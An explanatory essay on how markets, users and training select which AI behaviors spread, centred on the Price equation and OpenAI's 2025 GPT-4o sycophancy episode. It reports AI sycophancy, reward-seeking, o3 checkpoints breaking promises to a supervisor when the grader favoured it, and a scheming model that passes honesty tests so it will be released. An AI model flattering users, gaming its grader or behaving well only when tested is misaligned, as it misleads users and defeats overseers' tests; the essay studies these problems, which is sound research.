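# How markets and users shape which AI behaviors spread

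## What it means for a market to select AI behavior

Market selection in artificial intelligence occurs when companies, investors and users keep, extend and imitate the models and products that attract more use, revenue or approval, and drop the others. The behaviors of the successful models and products spread with them. If people return more often to a chatbot that praises them, its maker earns more and builds the next version on the same foundations, and competitors have a reason to make their own chatbots praise people. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery to become widespread. Honesty could spread in the same unplanned way if people abandoned assistants that make things up.

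### Models, versions and products

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, which sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the program writes next. At this stage the model only continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers train it further, or fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company trains the raw model on ideal responses, then has it write its own answers, rates them on a mix of signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A procedure called gradient descent makes the adjustments. Some developers take part of the rating from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers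 people prefer.

A version is one frozen set of weights with a name, such as GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A product is the app people open. It combines a version with a chat window, memory of earlier conversations, web search, filters, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the company places before the user's messages.

A company can therefore change how a product behaves through training, instructions or the interface, and some of these are much faster than others. To correct ChatGPT's behavior in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous model took around 24 hours more.

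Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much the layers around a model affect its test scores. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the ordinary chat window and through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model directly. Across seven systems and nine tests, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API questions did not reliably close the gap. Some of it may come from slightly different weights, since the companies do not disclose exactly which model answers in the chat window.

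### The three conditions of selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many successors each one leaves, and successors must resemble what they came from. None of these requirements involves genes, so products can meet them too.

There are many AI models and versions to select from. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and built each one from many small adjustments that it had tested separately. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. But a market can select for or against a behavior only if models differ in it. If every assistant flatters to the same degree, users who dislike flattery cannot choose one that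 flatters less.

Unequal success means that some products gain users, revenue and investment while others lose them. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a 2026 post on economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, traces the effects of a single purchase. When a customer chooses an OpenAI model over one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI earns more revenue and produces more of what sells. The choice may also sway other customers and help finance the infrastructure around the model. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) treats retention, the share of users who come back, and switching between products as the signals of success. The market selects a behavior only when a product's success depends on that behavior. If an assistant gains a hundred million users because it comes preinstalled on a phone, its behavior spreads without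 being selected by the market.

Inheritance is the least obvious condition, because a new model may be trained from scratch. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists weights, architecture, the training recipe and the dataset as things that can pass from one model to the next. Users' reactions to earlier answers also pass down when a developer trains the next version on them, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Rivals inherit by imitating a successful product, copying a published recipe, or using distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model.

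Distillation can pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models transmit behavioral traits through hidden signals in data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, have it continue number sequences or chess games, filter out any trace of owls, and train a student on what remains. Teacher and student start from the same underlying model, so the test is more relevant to a company's own successor models than to its rivals' models. The effect doesn't seem to build up over time. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through repeated rounds of distillation and found that they generally faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's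 writing got worse.

Laufer and colleagues found the same mix of similarity and change among models on Hugging Face. Models in the same family resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more like each other than like the parent. Models change quickly and in a shared direction, presumably because people who adapt the same model often want similar things from it.

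An equation from population genetics, the Price equation, separates what selection does from what happens in the passage to the next version:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a product shows, w is how much its use grows, w̄ is the average growth, and Δz is how much the trait changes in the product's next version. Suppose two assistants each hold half of all conversations. The first flatters in 30% of its conversations and the second in 10%, so the average is 20%. Over a year, the first assistant's traffic triples and the second's stays flat. The first now has three quarters of all conversations, and the average is 25%, although neither product has changed. That five-point rise is the first term. Now suppose the first assistant's developer releases a successor that flatters in only 20% of conversations. The second term is minus 7.5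 points, and the average ends at 17.5%, lower than it began. A trait can therefore decline in a market that rewards it, as long as developers reduce it faster than users' choices spread it.

### Four meanings of "spread"

To say that a behavior is spreading can mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

1. More models show it. Researchers can give many models the same test and count how many display the behavior.
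2. More conversations contain it. This takes a random sample of real conversations, with each product weighted by its use.
3. Later versions keep it. Here the test is the same for each successive version of one product.
4. Rivals copy it. The behavior must appear in a competitor's product after it succeeded elsewhere, and there must be some evidence of descent, such as shared training data or a documented decision. Without that, two companies may have arrived at the same behavior separately by courting the same customers.

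How common a behavior is can depend enormously on whether we count models or conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025, and Wang and colleagues cite a figure above 900 million for 2026. A change to one of ChatGPT's defaults reaches more people than thousands of obscure models do. Outsiders can rarely measure conversations at this scale because the companies hold the logs and only occasionally publish reports on them.

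Comparing versions of a model is easier but can also mislead. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions. In the chat window, graders scored GPT-4o as producing about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as its successor GPT-5, counting both flattery and reinforcing delusions as harmful. This suggests that the behavior declined between versions, but the size of the decline depended on how the models were accessed. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The researchers also tested one API model twice, two months apart, under the same name, and its behavior reversed completely. A study that tests a model once, through the API, may misjudge both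 how common a behavior is and whether it lasts.

### Who does the selecting

Developers make the first selection, and others take over after release. Before a release, OpenAI puts a candidate through test datasets, safety checks and hands-on sessions that its staff call "vibe checks". It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats this kind of evaluation-guided choice among candidates as the counterpart of differences in reproductive success among organisms.

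| Selector | Chooses among | What tends to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Test versions of the next model | Evaluation scores, staff judgment, A/B tests |
| Individual users | Released assistants and apps | Helpfulness, tone, price, habit |
| Businesses | Models reached through an API, and products built on them | Performance on their own tasks, cost, reliability |
| Governments, as buyers | Suppliers that meet their terms | Written requirements, security, control |
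| App platforms | Apps that want a listing | Store rules, age ratings |
| Courts and regulators | Products already in use | The law and evidence of harm |

These selectors influence one another. Users can choose only from what developers release and platforms carry. Developers try to predict what users and buyers will want, so popular taste can eliminate a candidate before the public sees it. Courts and regulators, by contrast, mostly remove or restrict products and leave the other selectors to decide what replaces those products.

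### Traits that win and traits that ride along

Suppose a software company buys a model because it writes good code, and the model also flatters the programmers who use it. The model sells well, so flattery spreads. Did the market favor flattery?

According to the standard account in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010), a process selects *for* a trait only if having the trait causes greater success. A trait that merely accompanies the cause also becomes more common, but the process has not selected for it. In the story as told, the market selected for coding skill, and flattery became more common because it accompanied that skill.

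Sales figures cannot confirm that story if every strong coding model also flatters. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made a more radical claim about biology, that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favored. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, and that experiments routinely separate causes by removing one trait and leaving the other. The coding model's vendor could give some customers a version with the same skill but no flattery. If they renew at the same rate as other customers, flattery spread only because it came with the skill. If they renew less often, customers were also paying for the flattery, whatever reasons they gave for buying.

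If flattery only accompanies a trait that sells, a developer can remove it without losing sales, but if flattery itself sells, some competitor has a reason to bring it back. Removal is less straightforward when flattery doesn't sell but depends on the same mechanism as a trait that does.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of selection. Each population had twenty AI agents, which ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and differed only in their system prompts. The agents attempted five-digit arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and earned money for each answer. Those that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. In one market, agents were fined for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, agents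 paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote but were not fined for mistakes. Average output length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Wrong answers carried no penalty. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so prompts that saved tokens, such as "You are a silent calculator", also made its answers less accurate. Length and accuracy correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and about as strongly in a control group where the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy in that group rose to 67%, though with ten runs the rise could be chance. Rewording the prompts therefore does not by itself explain the collapse in accuracy.

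The market was small and artificial, with one model and one kind of task, and its customers paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Real customers who checked the sums would have put the silent calculators out of business. The result applies best where people can't easily check answers or don't bother to, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this is true of some real uses.

### Whether the winning traits benefit people

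A Marginal Revolution post gives a fairly optimistic answer to whether the traits that win in the market are good for the people who live with them. A model "reproduces" if it pleases its customer, which favors usefulness and also some sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. The post describes these pressures as "relatively benign". Its main concern is armies, which value extreme obedience and will pay for models that have it. The danger then comes from evil or mistaken people giving the orders.

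Evolutionary theorists are more worried, but much of their concern is about AI that evolves outside human control. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who likens today's AI to domesticated animals, thinks the three overstate how close the dangerous kind of evolution is. The three answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that a threat this serious calls for precaution even without scientific certainty. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing power and therefore which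 lineages grow.

Even when humans control which AI behaviors spread, the results depend on what people choose and why. The optimistic view assumes that what pleases customers is usually good for them. That is plausible for code, because the user can see whether it runs. It is much less obvious for advice about a marriage or a business plan, which the user judges within seconds, months before learning whether it was good. And many of the people affected by an employer's or an army's AI system had no part in choosing it.

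## How choosing among products differs from training a model

People make some AI behaviors more common and others rarer at four levels. A developer fits the model to examples, reinforces the answers that score well, and picks one finished candidate to release. Users and buyers then choose among the available products. Training can change one behavior and leave most of the model unchanged, but a customer has to accept or reject the whole product.

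### From single words to whole products

Take a model in training that has to continue the words "The capital of France is". It gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 10%, and spreads the remaining 30% over the rest of its vocabulary. The next word in the example is "Paris", so the loss, the usual measure of a model's error, is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A model that was certain of "Paris" would have a loss of zero. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss (the slope), and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

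new weight = old weight − step size × slope

When the training text says "Paris" where the model might have predicted "Lyon", gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make "Paris" slightly more likely in that context and "Lyon" slightly less. It calculates the direction in which to change billions of weights at once, without any competition between rival versions of the model, and the program repeats this over trillions of words. Each step depends only on the slope of the error at the model's current weights, so the process has no foresight. It also reproduces the faults of the examples along with their merits.

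Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scorer rates each one. The scorer may be a reward model, whose ratings stand in for people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as running the code the model wrote. If the model writes eight answers to a math problem and two are correct, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the average score is 0.25. A common method then raises the probability of each correct answer with a weight of 0.75, its score minus the average, and lowers the probability of each wrong answer with a weight of 0.25.

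Gradient descent still updates the weights, but the score now covers a whole answer. Every word of a correct answer gets credit, including words that didn't help make it correct. If the correct answers happen to open with "Great question!", the model will generate that phrase more often.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and show that it follows the Price equation. Their population consists of question-and-answer pairs, and an answer's growth is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. The equation's second term, which measures how an answer's trait changes from one version of the model to the next, is zero for any trait that readers can see in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version writes it.

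They tried this first in a toy system of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, where reward depended only on an answer's quality. Another trait, which earned no reward, became more common when the researchers correlated it positively with quality and rarer when they correlated it negatively. The trait could not spread if no answer had it at the start. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training.

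When a developer chooses among finished candidate models, the choice doesn't change any model's weights. The candidates may differ in their training data, their reward signals and how much each signal counts. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behavior that training produces. The developer accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole, so if one with fresher data, a better memory and a warmer tone does best, the result alone doesn't show which of these differences was responsible. Testing each change separately helps, but changes that look good alone can do harm together, as OpenAI suspected after its April 2025 update. The advantage of choosing among finished candidates is that people can reject one because they foresee a harm that no test has measured yet.

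Users and buyers judge an even larger package, which includes the price, the brand and the app. Someone who cancels a subscription rarely tells the company which answer finally led them to leave. The cancellation affects which company has the money, the data and the motive to keep building models the way it does, but it doesn't change any model's weights.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats all four levels as one kind of process. A training loop carries the rewarded copies of a model into the next round and drops the others, and a customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one. The paper represents every such procedure by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. This simplification is reasonable for some purposes, but it leaves out most of what separates the levels.

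| | Gradient descent on examples | Reinforcement learning | Developer's choice | Users' and buyers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Weights, in tiny steps | Answers to the same question | Finished candidates | Products, with their price and brand |
| Basis of the score | Each predicted word | Each answer or finished task | Tests, ratings, trial usage | Use, renewal, spending |
| Where credit goes | To each weight, word by word | To a whole answer | To a whole candidate | To a whole product or company |
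| Typical speed | Seconds per step | Minutes per step | Weeks or months | Seconds for an app, years for a contract |
| Foresight | None | As far as the end of the task | Staff can anticipate harm | People plan for themselves, rarely for the market |
| What passes on | Weights | Weights | Weights, data and recipe | Revenue, user data, a product to copy |

### Why three bits can be enough

Information theory measures a choice by the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify it. Specifying one of eight candidates takes three answers, so the choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and less if the winner was predictable.

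Training a model provides far more information than choosing among products. A company that chose the best of eight candidates five times a year would get at most 15 bits a year, or three per choice. In training on text, if a model gave the word "Paris" a 60% chance, seeing that word provides −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits, and the training text contains trillions of words. Training that marks answers right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, but it can score many answers. A small arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues scored 12,800 in each run (100 updates, 16 questions per update, eight answers per question), for a maximum of 12,800 bits.

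A market choice can't teach a model French or calculus, but it selects among candidates that already have whatever training put into them. Picking one of eight candidates takes three bits of information, however much each has learned. The choice can also affect later training. If the developer keeps a new reward signal because the candidate trained on it won, that signal will affect every answer in the next training run. Information from repeated choices also adds up, so ten rounds of picking one in eight provide up to 30 bits, enough to identify one sequence of choices among about a billion.

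The choices of hundreds of millions of users contain far more than three bits of information, but a developer who uses them only to decide which candidate to release reduces them to that one decision.

Evolution has a similar bottleneck. In the 1960s, the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a lineage still adapting to its environment does worse than one that has already adapted. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, found that Kimura's model did not fit experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* and developed a more general account. In it, the fitness a lineage forgoes while poorly matched to its environment limits how much information it can gain. If markets work at all similarly, gaining information about which products are better requires customers to spend time with ones that turn out to be worse.

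### The best of eight

The effect of a choice on a trait depends heavily on what else the test measures. For example, a developer might have eight candidates that differ in benefit, b (how much good they do their users in the long run), and appeal, a (how much people like them in a short trial). Both are standard normal, meaning they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score in the trial is b + 2a, which counts appeal twice as heavily as benefit, and the developer releases the candidate with the highest score.

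The highest of eight standard normal draws is about 1.42 on average (1.424, to be more precise). The winner's score is therefore about 1.42 standard deviations above the average, and each trait moves with the score according to their covariance:

expected gain in b = 1.424 × Cov(b, score) / SD(score)

The formula for a has the same form. If benefit and appeal are uncorrelated, the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Its covariance is 1 with benefit and 2 with appeal. The winner gains 1.424 × 1/√5, or about 0.64, in benefit and 1.424 × 2/√5, or about 1.27, in appeal. The developer would have gained 1.42 in benefit by testing benefit alone, so more than half of the possible improvement in benefit is lost, though users still end up better off than with an average candidate.

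If the correlation between benefit and appeal is instead −0.6, as it might be if useful answers were often unwelcome, the variance of the score falls to 1 + 4 + 4 × (−0.6) = 2.6. The score's covariance is 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2 with benefit and 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 with appeal. The winner loses about 0.18 in benefit and gains about 1.24 in appeal. A developer who looked only at how much people liked the winner would barely notice a difference from the first case.

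In this case, choosing the winner reduces benefit on average once the correlation between benefit and appeal falls below −0.5. If the test counts appeal k times as heavily as benefit, the threshold is −1/k. A test that weighted the two equally would never reduce benefit on average. A developer that can measure benefit can therefore address the problem by giving benefit more weight in the test, even when benefit and appeal conflict.

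One bad choice of this kind does little damage. With a correlation of −0.6, the winner is less beneficial than the average candidate only about 57% of the time. But if every round starts from the last winner and the new candidates vary just as much, the losses add up to about 1.8 standard deviations of benefit over ten rounds. Testing 100 candidates instead of eight raises the expected loss per round to 0.31 standard deviations.

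These numbers are invented, and only evidence about real assistants can show what the correlation is. The arithmetic is the same as in hitchhiking, where an unrewarded trait becomes more or less common depending on its covariance with what is rewarded. At the developer's level, though, each step replaces the entire model.

### Routes from the market back into training

Market choices affect behavior much more precisely when a developer turns them into training data. This happens most directly with thumbs ratings, because users rate one answer rather than the whole product, and the developer can reward or penalize that answer. A million ratings carry up to a million bits of information, compared with one bit for a decision about whether to release a model. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback sometimes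 favors agreeable answers. When ratings are used in training, a preference that would have only slightly influenced which candidate model was chosen can shape answers throughout the training run.

Logged chats can show whether an assistant's answers helped, even when users never rate them. If someone asks the same question three times in different words, the first two answers probably failed. Where its terms and privacy settings permit, a developer can train on these conversations, using the reactions as a score or using only the questions as practice material for the next model. Even when the developer uses only the questions, success in the market changes the training, because the questions come from the people the product has attracted. For example, an assistant collects more programming problems if it is popular with programmers, and more conversations about loneliness if it is popular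 with lonely people.

Staff see what sells, or what causes complaints, and change a model's training targets by rewriting the tests and reward signals. This is slower than feeding clicks directly into a reward signal, but it lets them judge what the clicks mean, and they may decide to act against what the clicks favor. After users complained about flattery in 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

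A developer can also learn from a rival's customers by copying the rival's product. It can train its own model on the rival's answers, which is called distillation, or imitate the product's visible features. The imitator usually knows that the rival succeeded but not why, so it may copy the cheerful tone along with the accurate code.

### When the levels pull in different directions

A developer may train an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off practice environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task. As *Alignment by Socialization* points out, finishing then earns a reward in every situation, including those where a customer would want the agent to stop and ask. After release, a platform may cut off an agent that breaks a rule, however well it does the job, and buyers may reject an agent for the persistence that training rewarded.

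The market could also favor a trait that training has suppressed. For example, a developer might reward an assistant for admitting what it doesn't know, and some users might then leave for a competitor that always has an answer.

When a developer builds a new version on the old one's weights, much of the change between versions comes from training. This change is the second term of the Price equation. Training usually has the larger effect in the short run, since a single release can change a trait more than a year of users switching products. The market matters more over several releases, because it influences what developers train for and which of them can afford to continue.

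Conflict can also arise before release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is about which motivations training is likely to leave in a model. Its principle is that a pattern inside the model gains influence if it causes behavior that leads to the pattern being selected. "Motivation" here means only a tendency to choose actions that bring about some result, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

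The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that aims only to write correct code will fail those, so it earns less than one that aims to pass every test and impress the reward model. The motivation the developer intended is therefore not the one that training favors most. Three other kinds can earn the maximum:

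- *Reward-seeking*, which aims at the score itself. It belongs to a broader family of motivations that aim at being selected or at something close to it.
- *Scheming*, which aims at something that lies beyond selection, such as long-term power, and treats a good score as a means of getting there.
- A patchwork of narrower habits that together happen to produce high scores.

The tests developers run before releasing a model can select against behavior that earns high reward. In what the essay calls an honest test, the developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeking model accepts and so reveals its motive, and the developer can then retrain or discard it. A scheming model has a reason to refuse, because it needs to be released. A developer who relies on such tests might therefore remove the reward-seekers and keep the schemers.

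If the essay is right about this, the foresight row in the table above is incomplete. A dog doesn't know what its breeder wants, but a capable enough model could work out what its developer or customers reward and behave accordingly. The essay also notes that developers may well keep training their models during use. Customers' reactions would then act as training rewards almost immediately, and the third and fourth levels would partly merge with the second.

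The essay allows that the highest-scoring motivation may not always win. Many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges a larger omission, that a model's own reflection and deliberation could change its motivations.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

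Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends whenever the scorer rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used saved checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

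Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these roles. They then gave each copy a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

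| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the big change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The model could evidently keep its word, which is slightly encouraging, but its honesty depended heavily on who was supposed to be rewarding it.

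A similar pattern appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with the preferences of users or leadership, or with an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

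The finding may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The o3 checkpoints came from partway through development, so they don't show how the released product behaved.

If reward-seeking is common, it undermines the developer's choice among candidate models, because that choice relies on tests and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could score highly on safety evaluations and then behave differently where oversight is weak or absent. Customers would be the first to find out, but of everyone who chooses among models, they have the least precise means of correcting the problem.

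Training may favor reward-seeking over more specific habits because working out what the scorer rewards helps on nearly all tasks, while a habit such as checking one's arithmetic helps only on some. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. The variety required follows a power law, growing as the starting rate falls.

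Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to base such arguments on measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training setups. The coauthors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

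Variety among a product's users may also affect which behaviors spread. Skill at tax law attracts people with tax questions, but a pleasant manner can attract almost anyone, so a product with a very broad public could face more pressure to be pleasant than to be good at any one thing. This is much harder to test than the corresponding effect in training. A developer can record every answer and score in a training run, but when a customer switches to a competitor, one company has the conversations from before the switch and the other has those from after.

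## GPT-4o: a model shaped by tests, complaints and attached users

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, is the best-documented case of market selection shaping an AI model's behavior. OpenAI published two post-mortems of an update that went wrong. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported decisions that the post-mortems had left out. From these sources, we can tell who made the choice at most steps and what criterion they used.

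### How HH won its test

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers cared whether a demonstration impressed people and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

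OpenAI was also used to releasing updates that users liked without knowing exactly what they liked about them. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that experiments showed users tended to prefer an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem.

For the April 2025 update, engineers built many candidates, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. Users' tastes first influenced the update through thumbs ratings, which served as a reward in training. OpenAI then used users' behavior to choose among the finished candidates. It gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests to some of its users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside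 the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning in its second post-mortem. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some felt the behavior was "slightly" off. According to both accounts, the company weighed its testers' doubts against good scores and a successful A/B test, and released HH.

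Some OpenAI staff noticed the fault before release, but they had only an impression to weigh against several metrics, none of which measured flattery. OpenAI's guidelines prohibited sycophancy, but its release checks didn't include a test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Withdrawal and the return to GG

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Its release notes described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH.

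OpenAI decided to withdraw HH in response to users' complaints and, as far as the public record shows, did so before customers had a chance to leave. A weekend is too short for a company to learn much from cancellations, and neither post-mortem mentions a fall in usage.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second post-mortem, the company said it believed that the changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

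Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 3 points on the primary signal and gains 4 points from thumbs ratings. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total reward, flattery scores 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 4 = −1.6, and training makes it rarer. With the same scores but equal weights, flattery gets +0.5, and training makes it more common. In this example, training favors flattery whenever thumbs ratings make up more than three sevenths of the reward.

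OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI accepted GG's flattery because GG was better than its predecessors at math, science and coding, and going back further would have lost those gains. It relied on a rewritten system prompt to restrain GG, although it later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that a system prompt has less effect on a model's answers than further training does.

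Signs of trouble had appeared before HH, in March, when Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, and the family of one sued OpenAI. These cases can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway, but they do show that withdrawing HH did not end the concern about ChatGPT's behavior.

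### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model against sycophancy by scoring its answers to realistic conversations and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

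When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The model restored in August flattered users more than its replacement did, although complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of it in April.

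By mid-October, Altman had announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The protest can't fully explain this, since OpenAI had already promised a choice of personalities in April, saying that one default could not suit 500 million people. Selectable personalities also mean that some of the selection between AI behaviors happens within one product. Someone who wants a warmer assistant can have one without imposing it on everyone else or switching to a competitor.

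That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November, Altman issued a "code red" to get GPT-5.2 out, ITPro reported.

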